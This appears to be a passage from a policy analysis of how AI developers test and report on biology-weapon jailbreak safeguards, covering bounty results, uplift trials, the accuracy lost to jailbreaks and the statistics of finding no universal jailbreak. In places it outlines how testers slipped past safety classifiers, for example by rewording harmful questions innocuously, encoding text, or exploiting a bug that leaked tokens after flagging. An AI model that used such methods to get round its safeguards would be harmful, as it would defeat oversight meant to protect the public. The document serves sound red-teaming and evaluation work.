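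The baseline would also be harder to measure. Anthropic could test eight models on Amazon's examples because a piece of code either exploits a flaw or doesn't. Nobody can safely test whether a model's advice would produce a working pathogen, so scorers would have to compare written answers or run trials with volunteers, as Anthropic has done. Such trials take far longer than a company should wait to respond to a new jailbreak, and publishing the comparisons in enough detail for others to check could help an attacker.

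Adding the four scores is also less suitable for the long biological projects that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic notes in the draft that when an attack depends on several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. Breadth can therefore matter more than anything else in these projects, but with addition, a high score for capability can make up for a breadth of zero. That is often right in hacking, where one exploit can be enough.

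Anthropic uses a safety margin in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests, and some requests that are very probably benign. It also reports that changes after launch made the classifiers block far fewer benign requests. A narrower margin should produce fewer minor jailbreaks, but it leaves less room for error before a request becomes dangerous. Outsiders would need to know how serious the remaining biological jailbreaks are to tell whether the change was worthwhile, and neither framework gives them a way to find out.

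## How many answers a dangerous attacker needs

A jailbreak that unblocks one biology question could be very dangerous if an attacker is stuck only on that question, but it is nearly useless to an attacker who needs fifty correct answers. Anthropic gives priority to universal jailbreaks because it expects an attacker closer to the second kind, a non-expert who needs help for months. Critics of the standard are concerned about experts, hackers and people who split up their tasks, who may need only a few forbidden answers or none.

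### The many-step model

Sharma and colleagues worked out what the second case implies in an appendix to their 2025 paper. They imagine a scientific process with a fixed number of steps, all of which must succeed. At each step the attacker has a 95% chance of success with an answer as detailed as an unguarded model's, a 50% chance with half that detail, and a 5% chance with less. They assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the other 40%, an estimate that comes from the best performer in Anthropic's 2024 bounty. The chance of getting through one step is then

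0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance of finishing the process is 0.77 multiplied by itself once for each step.

| Steps | Unguarded model | Guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

The benefit of the safeguards depends heavily on how many steps the process has. They hardly help with a single step, and they give reasonable protection with ten. For fifty steps, Sharma and colleagues, who simulated the process, report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

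The attacker in this model gets at least half of the detail at every step, so every answer would count as jailbroken under the half-detail threshold that Anthropic used to grade its bounty. The calculation never uses the 5% figure for poor answers, so the whole reduction comes from less detailed answers rather than refusals. Someone who won the bounty with ten answers at exactly half detail would have a 50% chance per step in this model, which is worse than the attacker it describes. The appendix is therefore a better argument for measuring the quality of jailbroken answers than for counting how many questions one method unblocks.

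Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration and list its weaknesses. Real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty, and a person who gets a wrong answer can often recover by asking again. They think the 60% figure overstates what most attackers could do, because it describes the best of more than a hundred people, who also received feedback on their answers. Their error bars don't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, which is probably the largest source of error.

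### Changing the assumptions

A simpler version shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a right one at each step, and a single wrong answer ruins the project. The chance of finishing ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance of finishing twenty is about 0.004%. On these assumptions, a collection of unreliable jailbreaks poses very little threat.

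Now suppose the attacker can try each step up to five times. If the tries are independent and the attacker can recognise a good answer, a step fails only when all five tries fail, which happens about 1% of the time. The chance of finishing all twenty steps rises to about 81%, even though each try is no more reliable than before.

In the table's second row, the attacker also asks five times but can't judge the answers, so goes with the majority. This assumes that the wrong answers all agree, which is the worst case for this tactic. In the fourth row, each failed try has a 5% chance of causing a ban that ends the project.

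| Assumptions | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 0.6% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| Five tries, attacker follows the majority | 2% | 0.05% | Almost 0 |
| Five tries, attacker recognises a good answer | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| The same, with a 5% risk of a ban at each failure | 67% | 44% | 13% |
| One method works on every step or on none | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Anthropic is worried about the case in the last row, where a single method works either on every step or on none. The steps are then no longer independent, so a longer project is no less likely to succeed. An average success rate of 60% fits both this row and the first, so you can't tell the two cases apart from the average alone. The 4.4% from Anthropic's automated test has the same problem. Real jailbreaks presumably fall between the two cases, since a trick that works on one question about a subject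 has a fair chance of working on the next.

Whether the attacker can recognise a good answer matters just as much. Hackers and trained biologists often can, and a biologist also needs fewer answers. If the biologist already knows fifteen of the twenty steps, the chance of success is about 8% even in the pessimistic first row, and it rises to 60% if only one step is missing. A novice who learns that an answer is wrong only when an experiment fails could need months for five tries.

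Anthropic's public demo gives some idea of how much work the tries involve. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that the four people who got all eight answers each spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Everyone who got past the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader. The final question took everyone who answered it at least three hours, even though they already had answers to the other seven. At about six hours a question, a project with fifty questions would take about 300 hours, or less than eight weeks of full-time work. But these people belong in the third row of the table because they had the grader's feedback, and a novice working alone would be closer to the second.

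### What jailbreaks do to the answers

Over a long project, small losses in the quality of each answer add up, so the many-step argument depends on how much damage a jailbreak does. Researchers can't easily check whether an answer about weapons is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They took maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions, made models refuse them, then jailbroke the models and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys:

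(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

They counted only the questions that the jailbroken model actually answered, so that refusals didn't distort the figure.

The most damaging attack on maths removed 92% of the model's accuracy, so a model that normally solves 94% of a set of school problems would solve under 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack got past the refusals and how much accuracy was lost. They also rewrote problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse them. Some attacks then got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. A tester who counts only refusals would therefore give the same rating to two attacks that get past them equally often, even if one destroys most of the model's accuracy and the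 other almost none.

The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried on Claude Opus 4 had taxes of 34% and 56%, in the middle of this range. Anthropic's demo gives a third estimate. Averaged over its eight questions, successful answers earned about 70% of the points that an unguarded model's answers did. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, although the jailbroken answers scored slightly better on the second question (4.8 against 4.4). Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the 70% is a poor measure of how good the answers could have become with more work.

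All these measurements come from models that stronger ones have since replaced. Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that most attacks reduced the largest model's performance about as much as the others'. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that stronger Claude models lost less accuracy. The researchers, all from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as it could, lost 7.7%.

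Both results may be right. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the text, so the model has to decode the question before it can answer. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of transcripts and found that weaker models often failed at the decoding, while stronger models managed it. Nikolić and colleagues used a different mix of attacks, on models from a single generation. The newer study is the better guide to current systems because it used stronger models and most of its jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had been attacking real safeguards.

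The average of 7.7% is still a poor guide to how much accuracy an attacker would lose, because most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer work. Zhu and colleagues tested each with 25 harmful biology prompts against Anthropic's newest classifier, and most got almost nothing through. Several attacks that did get through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique from AISI, got between 92% and 100% of the prompts through and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on each of the three protected models. On Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the reduction was about 2%. The researchers also found that versions of the attack that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did no more damage to the answers.

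In the many-step model, these losses compound. If a jailbreak cuts the chance of success at each step by a third, an attacker's chance of finishing fifty steps falls to less than a hundred-millionth of what it would be with an unguarded model. With a loss of 7.7% per step, it falls to about a fiftieth, and with a loss of 2%, to more than a third. These figures are only illustrative, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions is not the same as the chance of getting a laboratory step right. But they suggest that degraded answers protect well against most attacks and very little against the best one.

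There is some evidence that jailbreaks reduce a model's performance more on harder tasks. The average loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task, which the model had to carry out instead of just answering questions, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 40%. This pattern would be reassuring if it held generally, but OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 hardly affected the model's score on hacking exercises, which are also long tasks. The loss therefore probably depends more on the attack than on the kind of task.

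The capability that remains after a jailbreak also matters more than the percentage lost. Opus 4.6, jailbroken and thinking at length, did better on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak, and Anthropic considers Sonnet 4.5 capable enough to need ASL-3 protections. As models improve, a jailbreak that reduces a model's ability by a fifth may still leave an attacker with more capability than the developer would have wanted anyone to have a year earlier.

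In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still cited degraded answers from jailbroken models as a reason for confidence, though it acknowledged that its testing had been limited. Three months later, Zhu and colleagues recommended that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks meaningfully degrading answers. Their evidence is strong enough that Anthropic should drop this argument, at least for attackers who can run an automated search or copy the results of one.

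### Trials with people

None of this shows whether correct answers would help a novice make progress. Researchers have tried to find out with uplift trials, which compare how well people do when given an AI system with how well others do when given only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped lab. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had no protocol, and nobody told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other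 76 to have only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6%) without them, a difference that chance could easily produce. People with the models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

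So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. With so few finishing, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a benefit that would worry a government.

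In the hardest task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group, but their orders were no more likely to be correct. The researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer, as Anthropic assumes. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

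The participants averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 900 each over the whole trial. Anthropic estimates that a weapons project would take "dozens" of questions. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many prompts would have been follow-ups and classifiers would have allowed most questions about ordinary laboratory technique. But if a real attacker asked even a tenth as many questions that classifiers would block, about 90, finding a separate jailbreak for each would be exhausting. If nearly all the questions were harmless, the attacker could get most of the help from the guarded model without jailbreaks. The trial ran without classifiers, so it doesn't show how many questions they would have blocked.

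Anthropic's two-day planning trial for Claude Opus 4 gave a less comforting result, though on an easier task. Plans scored 63% when participants had an unguarded model and 25% when they had only the internet. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, hired through two contracting firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists this as the only such trial reported by any of the seven AI developers it compared.

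Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the easiest alternative to access. It estimates the uplift for Opus 4 at 2.53 times, close to the 2.8 times at which it would consider ASL-3 protections necessary. The uplift was 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, and 1.53 times for its predecessor. With groups this small, the difference between 2.53 and 2.8 means very little, and Anthropic applied the protections anyway because it couldn't rule out the need for them. The upward trend matters more, since these models came out within months of one another.

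The two kinds of trial are easy to reconcile, because writing a plan mostly takes knowledge, which a model can supply quickly, while laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a novice has to learn by doing. Anthropic notes that experts disagree about how much this practical skill matters. The need for it probably favours the view that a novice needs help for a long time. It is less relevant to a trained biologist, who already has the skill and might want only the plan.

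Results for newer models are harder to find. Anthropic has listed a virology uplift trial among its tests for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. But for Claude Opus 4.6, the February risk report gave the planning score of the older Opus 4, because Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it still has to decide which protections apply. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it leaves outsiders with the least information about the models that could be most useful to an attacker.

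### A trial that would settle it

Participants in these trials could ask an unguarded model anything, as often as they liked, just as an attacker with a perfect universal jailbreak could. The results therefore estimate the most harm that safeguards could prevent. They don't show how someone would do with three good answers and refusals to everything else. Anthropic's 24-person trial came closest to testing limited access, because one group had to use a jailbreak, and that group did no better than people with only the internet. But participants could apply that single ready-made jailbreak to any question, so the trial tested a damaging universal jailbreak rather than several narrow ones.

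A trial could test how many answers an attacker needs by giving everyone the internet and a guarded model, then letting each group ask an unguarded model a different number of questions of their choice: none, one, five, twenty, or unlimited. If people with five questions did nearly as well as people with no limit, narrow jailbreaks would be dangerous, and finding no universal jailbreak should do little to reassure a developer. If only the unlimited group benefited, or only that group and the one with twenty questions, Anthropic would be right to prioritize universal jailbreaks. The group with no questions would be the baseline for measuring what a jailbreak adds. People with only the internet would be the wrong baseline, because guarded models already answer many harmless questions.

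The trial would need trained biologists as well as novices, because the number of answers an attacker needs is very different for people who can recognise a good one. It would also help to include wrong answers at the rate a real jailbreak produces them and see who notices.

Running this trial in a laboratory would be very expensive. With success as rare as Hong and colleagues found, detecting a doubling of the odds would take roughly 300 people in each group. Five groups of novices and five of biologists would require about 3,000 people, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. Measuring how far people get, as Hong and colleagues also did, would reduce that number considerably. Planning tasks would cost even less, but they leave out the practical skills that may matter most. The researchers would also have to decide how much to publish, since a list of the five questions that biologists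 found most useful would help attackers too.

In cybersecurity, a developer could run the same experiment without volunteers. The developer would give a guarded model a set of hacking exercises, let it consult an unguarded copy one, five or twenty times during each exercise, and record how many it solves. Grading is automatic, so each group could be as large as the computing budget allows, and the developer could repeat the test for every new model.

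## What it shows when testers find no universal jailbreak

Even if Anthropic is right to focus on universal jailbreaks, a failed search shows only that its testers didn't find one in the time they spent. How strongly this suggests that nobody could find one depends on who searched, for how long, and what would have counted as success. Anthropic has published enough about its searches for outsiders to examine these points in some detail.

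### The 2024 bounty

In the summer of 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released. About 800 people applied, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405, choosing them for their experience, free time and ethical judgment. The researchers counted only 183 of those invited as active, meaning that they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

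The researchers estimated the hours from query logs. They divided each person's log into short blocks of time, counted every block that contained a query, and chose the block length that best matched the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from the bottom of that range. That is a cautious choice, but the whole estimate depends on the survey answers, and people may overstate their hours.

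Anthropic gave every tester the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and told them how the system worked. It paid more for reports that answered more of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. For most of the programme, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

Testers sent in 113 reports. Anthropic set aside 28, mostly because they didn't qualify or attacked the wrong subject. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, and none answered all ten. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, and four answered the hardest. When the researchers required answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six even with all their reports combined.

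Sharma and colleagues think that even the partial successes overstate what the testers achieved. In the best reports, testers mostly reworded the question to sound innocent, or got the model to write so much that it touched on many items on the grading checklist. In one example, the prompt never mentioned the toxin the question was about, yet the answer scored 8 out of 12, against an average of 9.2 for the unguarded model. The researchers read the answer and judged it less useful than an unguarded one. They are probably right about a novice, who might not know how to apply a general answer to the specific task. An expert might know, and the researchers' judgment would be easier to trust if it had come from specialists outside the company.

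A later check gives the researchers some support. They ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts on a model trained never to refuse. Only about 16% got an answer with half the usual detail, probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The same prompts succeeded about 14% of the time on a model with refusal training, and 0.5% of the time on one that also had both classifiers. Much of the testers' 4,720 hours therefore seems to have gone into prompts that would have produced nothing useful from any model.

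One report did appear to contain answers to all ten questions. Anthropic investigated and found a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. It didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair if the aim is to judge the classifiers, but an attacker who got ten answers this way wouldn't care which component had failed. Anthropic later made another deployment mistake when it failed to run its classifiers on its contractors' platforms. Cunningham and colleagues also found in their own tests that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks.

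### Four later systems

The 2024 prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic to be a usable product, so the results for its successors matter more. Cunningham and colleagues compared four of them. The first, like the prototype, had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The second used a single classifier for the whole exchange. The third added an initial classifier, which needed less compute, to screen traffic. The fourth, the production system, replaced that initial classifier with the check on the model's internal activity.

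The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which produced answers to more than five of the eight questions at half detail, and universal jailbreaks, which produced answers to all eight.

| System | Model guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Time to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
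| Combined classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the only one |

The discovery times are hard to compare because testers reported their own and the averages cover different kinds of attack. The zero for the two-stage system is also hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues write that no attack on it matched an unguarded model's detail on every question. That standard is harder for an attack to meet than half the detail, though they may not intend a distinction between the two.

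High-risk vulnerabilities fell from about 19 per million queries on the first system to 9 on the two middle ones and 5 on the last. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are very small. If the first and last systems had been equally easy to break, their 14 vulnerabilities should have divided roughly in proportion to the number of queries, and the last system would have had one or none about 15% of the time by chance. By the same reasoning, it would have had none of the four universal jailbreaks about 37% of the time. So the absence of universal jailbreaks on the production system is, by itself, only weak evidence that it is harder to break than a system on which testers found four.

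The two-stage system's record looks stronger, since luck alone would produce it only about 9% of the time. Yet expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that system that a search of more than half a million queries had missed.

Between the second and third systems, Anthropic replaced four of the bounty's eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, and gave testers the old questions and their marking schemes to practise on. The practice material and the larger prize should have made testers more effective, so the last two systems may be somewhat better than the raw counts suggest, unless the new questions were harder.

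### How much a clean result rules out

For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of testing. A simple calculation shows what that can establish. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). If a rate is so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, it is reasonable to rule that rate out. The borderline is

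r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

If testers find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. If they find none in 1,736 hours, it could be as high as one per 580 hours. Any lower rate, including zero, is also possible in both cases.

For a lone attacker, 1,000 hours is about six months of full-time work, which would put off most people, but a large group could get through it quickly. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its standing bounty had averaged more than 100 active testers a month. If each of them spent ten hours a month, a rate of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours would give the group a new one every two and a half weeks. Nothing in the published results suggests that the rate is this high, but 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are too few to rule it out.

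Doubling the search time only halves the rate above which testers can rule out universal jailbreaks. To rule out rates above one per 10,000 hours, testers would have to work for 30,000 hours without finding one, more than six times the 2024 effort. No developer is likely to do that before each release.

Near misses are more informative than a count of zero because testers can estimate their rate from observed cases. Nine reports in 2024 answered more than six of the ten questions, or about one for every 520 hours. The production system had one high-risk vulnerability, a method that answers six or more of the eight questions, in 1,736 hours. With one find in *T* hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 4.7 / *T*, so such methods could be as common as one per 370 hours. For an attacker who can tolerate two refusals out of eight, that limit matters more than the absence of universal jailbreaks.

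AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so there was already good reason to think that the production system had some. A search that finds none is therefore mostly evidence about how rare or hard to find they are.

### When the hours don't count in full

The formula assumes a constant rate of discovery, testers who resemble real attackers, and a system that stays the same. Each assumption can fail, and the failures mostly make it less reassuring that testers found no universal jailbreak.

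People don't find jailbreaks at a constant rate, because they learn as they go. In the 2024 bounty, active testers averaged about 26 hours each over what Sharma and colleagues describe as a two-month programme. The one universal jailbreak of the combined classifier took 100 hours. If breaking a strong system takes one person 100 hours, 300 people who each spend ten hours will find nothing, while 30 people who each spend 100 hours may find several, though both groups would report 3,000 hours. Anthropic hasn't published how the hours were spread across testers, so outsiders can't tell which case its search resembles. A short search also misses late successes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* records one universal jailbreak in the February 2025 demo, where nobody got through every question until the last two days.

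Counting people instead of hours avoids any assumption about hours. None of 183 active testers succeeded in 2024, so by the same 5% rule, up to 1.6% of such people, or one in 61, might have succeeded with a similar effort. But a determined attacker may spend far longer than the average tester did.

The testers also differed from attackers in ways that could make the results overstate or understate the threat. Anthropic explained the system to them, marked their answers, and let them fail repeatedly without losing an account, while an attacker on the public product has none of these advantages. But Anthropic invited only people who had applied, and chose them partly for their ethics. AISI's experts, with inside information, often broke OpenAI's cyber safeguards within hours. If attackers include even a few people with comparable skill, or with an automated search like FAR.AI's, an average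 over 183 volunteers understates the threat.

The last assumption, that the system stays the same, is false. The prototype that withstood 4,720 hours of testing never became a product. Sharma and colleagues tested its more usable replacement by replaying the old prompts, and warn that nobody had designed attacks for the new version. Anthropic says it has since altered its classifiers repeatedly, partly to reduce their cost, and that it generally runs a dedicated bounty on the new version before a significant change. Retesting is the right response, but the count of hours starts again each time. Adding up hours across versions would be a mistake unless testers had learned something from the old attacks that carried over.

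The tested system may also differ from the one that customers use. Anthropic sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the versions on Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that the classifiers block the same content on all three. This should catch a classifier that is switched off on one service, but it wouldn't reveal a new attack that works on all three.

### Schneier's case against contests

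Security specialists had the same argument in the 1990s, when companies often advertised encryption products by offering a prize to anyone who could break them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) argued in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that if nobody claims such a prize, "it just means that no one won."

His first objection was that the contests were unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they treat any weakness as a valid finding, even one with no practical use yet. Contest organisers often hid the design and decided in advance what counted as a win. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize for decoding it. Nobody won, but cryptographers then broke FEAL repeatedly by other methods, and everyone came to agree that it was badly flawed.

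His second objection was that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each work for 100 hours may all try the same things, which amounts to far less than 1,000 hours of useful work, and some of them may not be competent. His third was that prizes seldom attract the best people. At a conservative $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize covered two weeks of a good analyst's time, with no guarantee of payment. Experts preferred paid work, or systems interesting enough to write a paper about.

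Schneier compared a contest to offering $10,000 to the first person who broke into his house and stole a book. If nobody did it, perhaps no burglar had heard of the offer, or perhaps one had got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take. He wrote that people trusted the established ciphers because experts had analysed them for years or decades.

These objections apply well to the 2024 bounty. It tested one system for a limited time, under rules that required ten answers to win. Reports with fewer than ten still revealed weaknesses, which a headline about universal jailbreaks leaves out. The two-stage classifiers resemble FEAL in that no bounty tester broke them completely, but experts working under other conditions did.

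Schneier's objections to publicity contests apply less well to Anthropic's current bounty programme. Anthropic held a second limited bounty, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ended on 18 May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Four days later it moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4, just released with the ASL-3 protections, and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums. Anthropic describes the programme as ongoing. Testers can report at any time, get free access to the latest model with its live classifiers, and can earn money for partial successes too. Many people have attacked successive versions over more than a year, which is closer to the long scrutiny Schneier wanted.

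When no tester finds a universal jailbreak, that result alone doesn't show that the testers were capable of finding one. Anthropic's testers broke the system with separate classifiers four times and the combined classifier once, so the programme attracts people who can find universal jailbreaks when the safeguards are weak enough. Anthropic could also secretly give some testers a version with a known weakness and time them. If most of them found it within 20 hours, finding no universal jailbreak in the real system would be much stronger evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

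Schneier's point about who examines a system is harder to answer. Outsiders analysed the established ciphers and published what they found. Anthropic doesn't publish its question set or the details of its classifiers, and it decides alone what counts as a jailbreak. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak would help attackers and a classifier, unlike a cipher, has no secret key to keep it safe once its design is known. But it means that the public has to take most of the evidence on trust. Schneier allowed that a well-designed contest can produce useful information and reward research, and these bounties seem to do that, though they are much better at finding jailbreaks than at certifying that there are none.

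### What testers gain by reporting

Finding no universal jailbreak also means less if the people who could find one have little reason to look for it and report it. In 2024 Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for completing surveys. Over 4,720 hours, that is about $20 an hour. Anthropic's later estimate of $520 an hour applied only to a skilled tester who succeeds. People deciding whether to enter have to allow for the likelihood of failure, and a security consultant could earn much more elsewhere.

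The 2024 rules also gave testers little reason to improve a partial answer, because one with half the detail earned as much as a complete one. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger rewards might have led people to find more powerful attacks. For its two most recent systems, Anthropic added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. It also raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions.

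This change better supports Anthropic's claim that no universal jailbreak exists, because the largest payment is for finding one. But Anthropic learns less about narrower attacks. A tester who can unblock three questions out of eight now earns less for reporting the method, and may withhold it in the hope of extending it. If critics are right that experts need only an answer or two, narrow jailbreaks would help those experts most, and the bounty pays least for them.

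Anthropic's February 2026 report put the top prize at $45,000 per universal jailbreak, although its public terms of 16 March say $35,000. Whether testers claim the prize is a rough test of how much a universal jailbreak costs to find. If they claim it regularly, a skilled person can find one with time and effort worth less than the prize. If the claims stop, the safeguards may have become too hard to break at that price, but testers may also have lost interest or found a better buyer. FAR.AI's lower limit on the cost of breaking Fable 5 with its toolkit is $14,000, well below either prize, so cost alone would not deter a tester who was confident of success.

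A tester could sell a jailbreak to several private buyers and still claim Anthropic's bounty afterward. But Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, so a tester who waits risks losing the bounty to someone else. Selling help with biological weapons also carries legal and moral risks that would deter most people. Nobody seems to have published a reliable price for such a jailbreak, so outsiders can't judge whether $45,000 is enough.

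Testers also have to give up publicity. They sign a confidentiality agreement that lets them disclose the programme's existence and their part in it, but not what they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Schneier listed prestige, money and boredom among the reasons good analysts do this work, and thought they were better off with paid analysis or with systems they could write papers about. The agreement rules out the papers and most of the prestige. It also weakens the evidence when Anthropic observes that no universal jailbreak is publicly known, because part of the reason may be that the people most likely to find one have promised not to talk about it.

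OpenAI has used similar programmes for biology and has been less open about the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised its main prize only to the first winner, and testing began on 16 September 2025. The GPT-5.5 bounty had the same rule and covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Under that rule, a tester who succeeds a day after the winner may get nothing for weeks of work, which is the risk that Schneier thought would keep experts away.

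OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of participants, the hours they spent or the number of successful attacks for any of these bounties. Without the hours, nobody outside the company can work out even the crude limit of 3 / *T*. A bounty with no announced winner could mean that hundreds of experts failed or that a dozen people tried for an afternoon. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and turned the programme into a permanent private one. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5, which had had a bounty since April. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won, because too few people had tried, or because it wanted to compete with Anthropic's prizes.

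## Whether developers narrowed their public claims openly

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's searches, so most of what they know about its safeguards comes from the company's own descriptions, which have become more modest. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied when the company first released a model under ASL-3, the test for safeguards was whether they "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Thirteen months later, Anthropic claimed only that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

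Claiming less is acceptable if readers can see the claim getting narrower. A company that learns its safeguards have limits should tell people, and the older wording promised more than anyone knew how to deliver. Four questions help to judge whether Anthropic narrowed its claims openly: whether it stated each limit where it made the claim, whether it kept the same threshold for success, whether it reported failures as prominently as successes, and what an ordinary reader would have concluded.

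### How the wording changed

The table lists the main steps, starting with the policy because Anthropic committed to this goal before it had safeguards that could meet it, although the version quoted dates from May 2025.

| Document | Date | What Anthropic required or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy | Version of May 2025 | Safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a capability |
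| Sharma and colleagues | February 2025 | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 estimated hours of testing |
| ASL-3 announcement | May 2025 | Measures limit universal jailbreaks and do not aim to stop others |
| Risk report | February 2026 | No "publicly known universal jailbreaks" since May 2025 |
| Post on Fable 5 | June 2026 | No universal jailbreak discovered "at the time of writing" |

The policy sounds strict but left a lot open. Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria, and the one on red teaming required it to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. An attacker who gets one useful answer hasn't elicited information consistently, so the later focus on universal jailbreaks had some basis in the policy from the start. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to say how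 many hours of testing would be enough or what result would count as failing, explaining that a principled pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor users and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. That explanation is reasonable, but the lack of a pass mark made it hard for Anthropic to fail its own test.

Sharma and colleagues replaced the general word "robust" with a claim that testers could check but that no longer covered narrow jailbreaks. But they were describing an experiment on a prototype, so the change didn't yet affect what Anthropic had promised about its products.

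In its ASL-3 announcement, Anthropic described the new measures as "narrowly focused". It said they were not meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks, to address dangers other than chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or to stop people from extracting single facts that are already widely available, such as a nerve agent's chemical formula.

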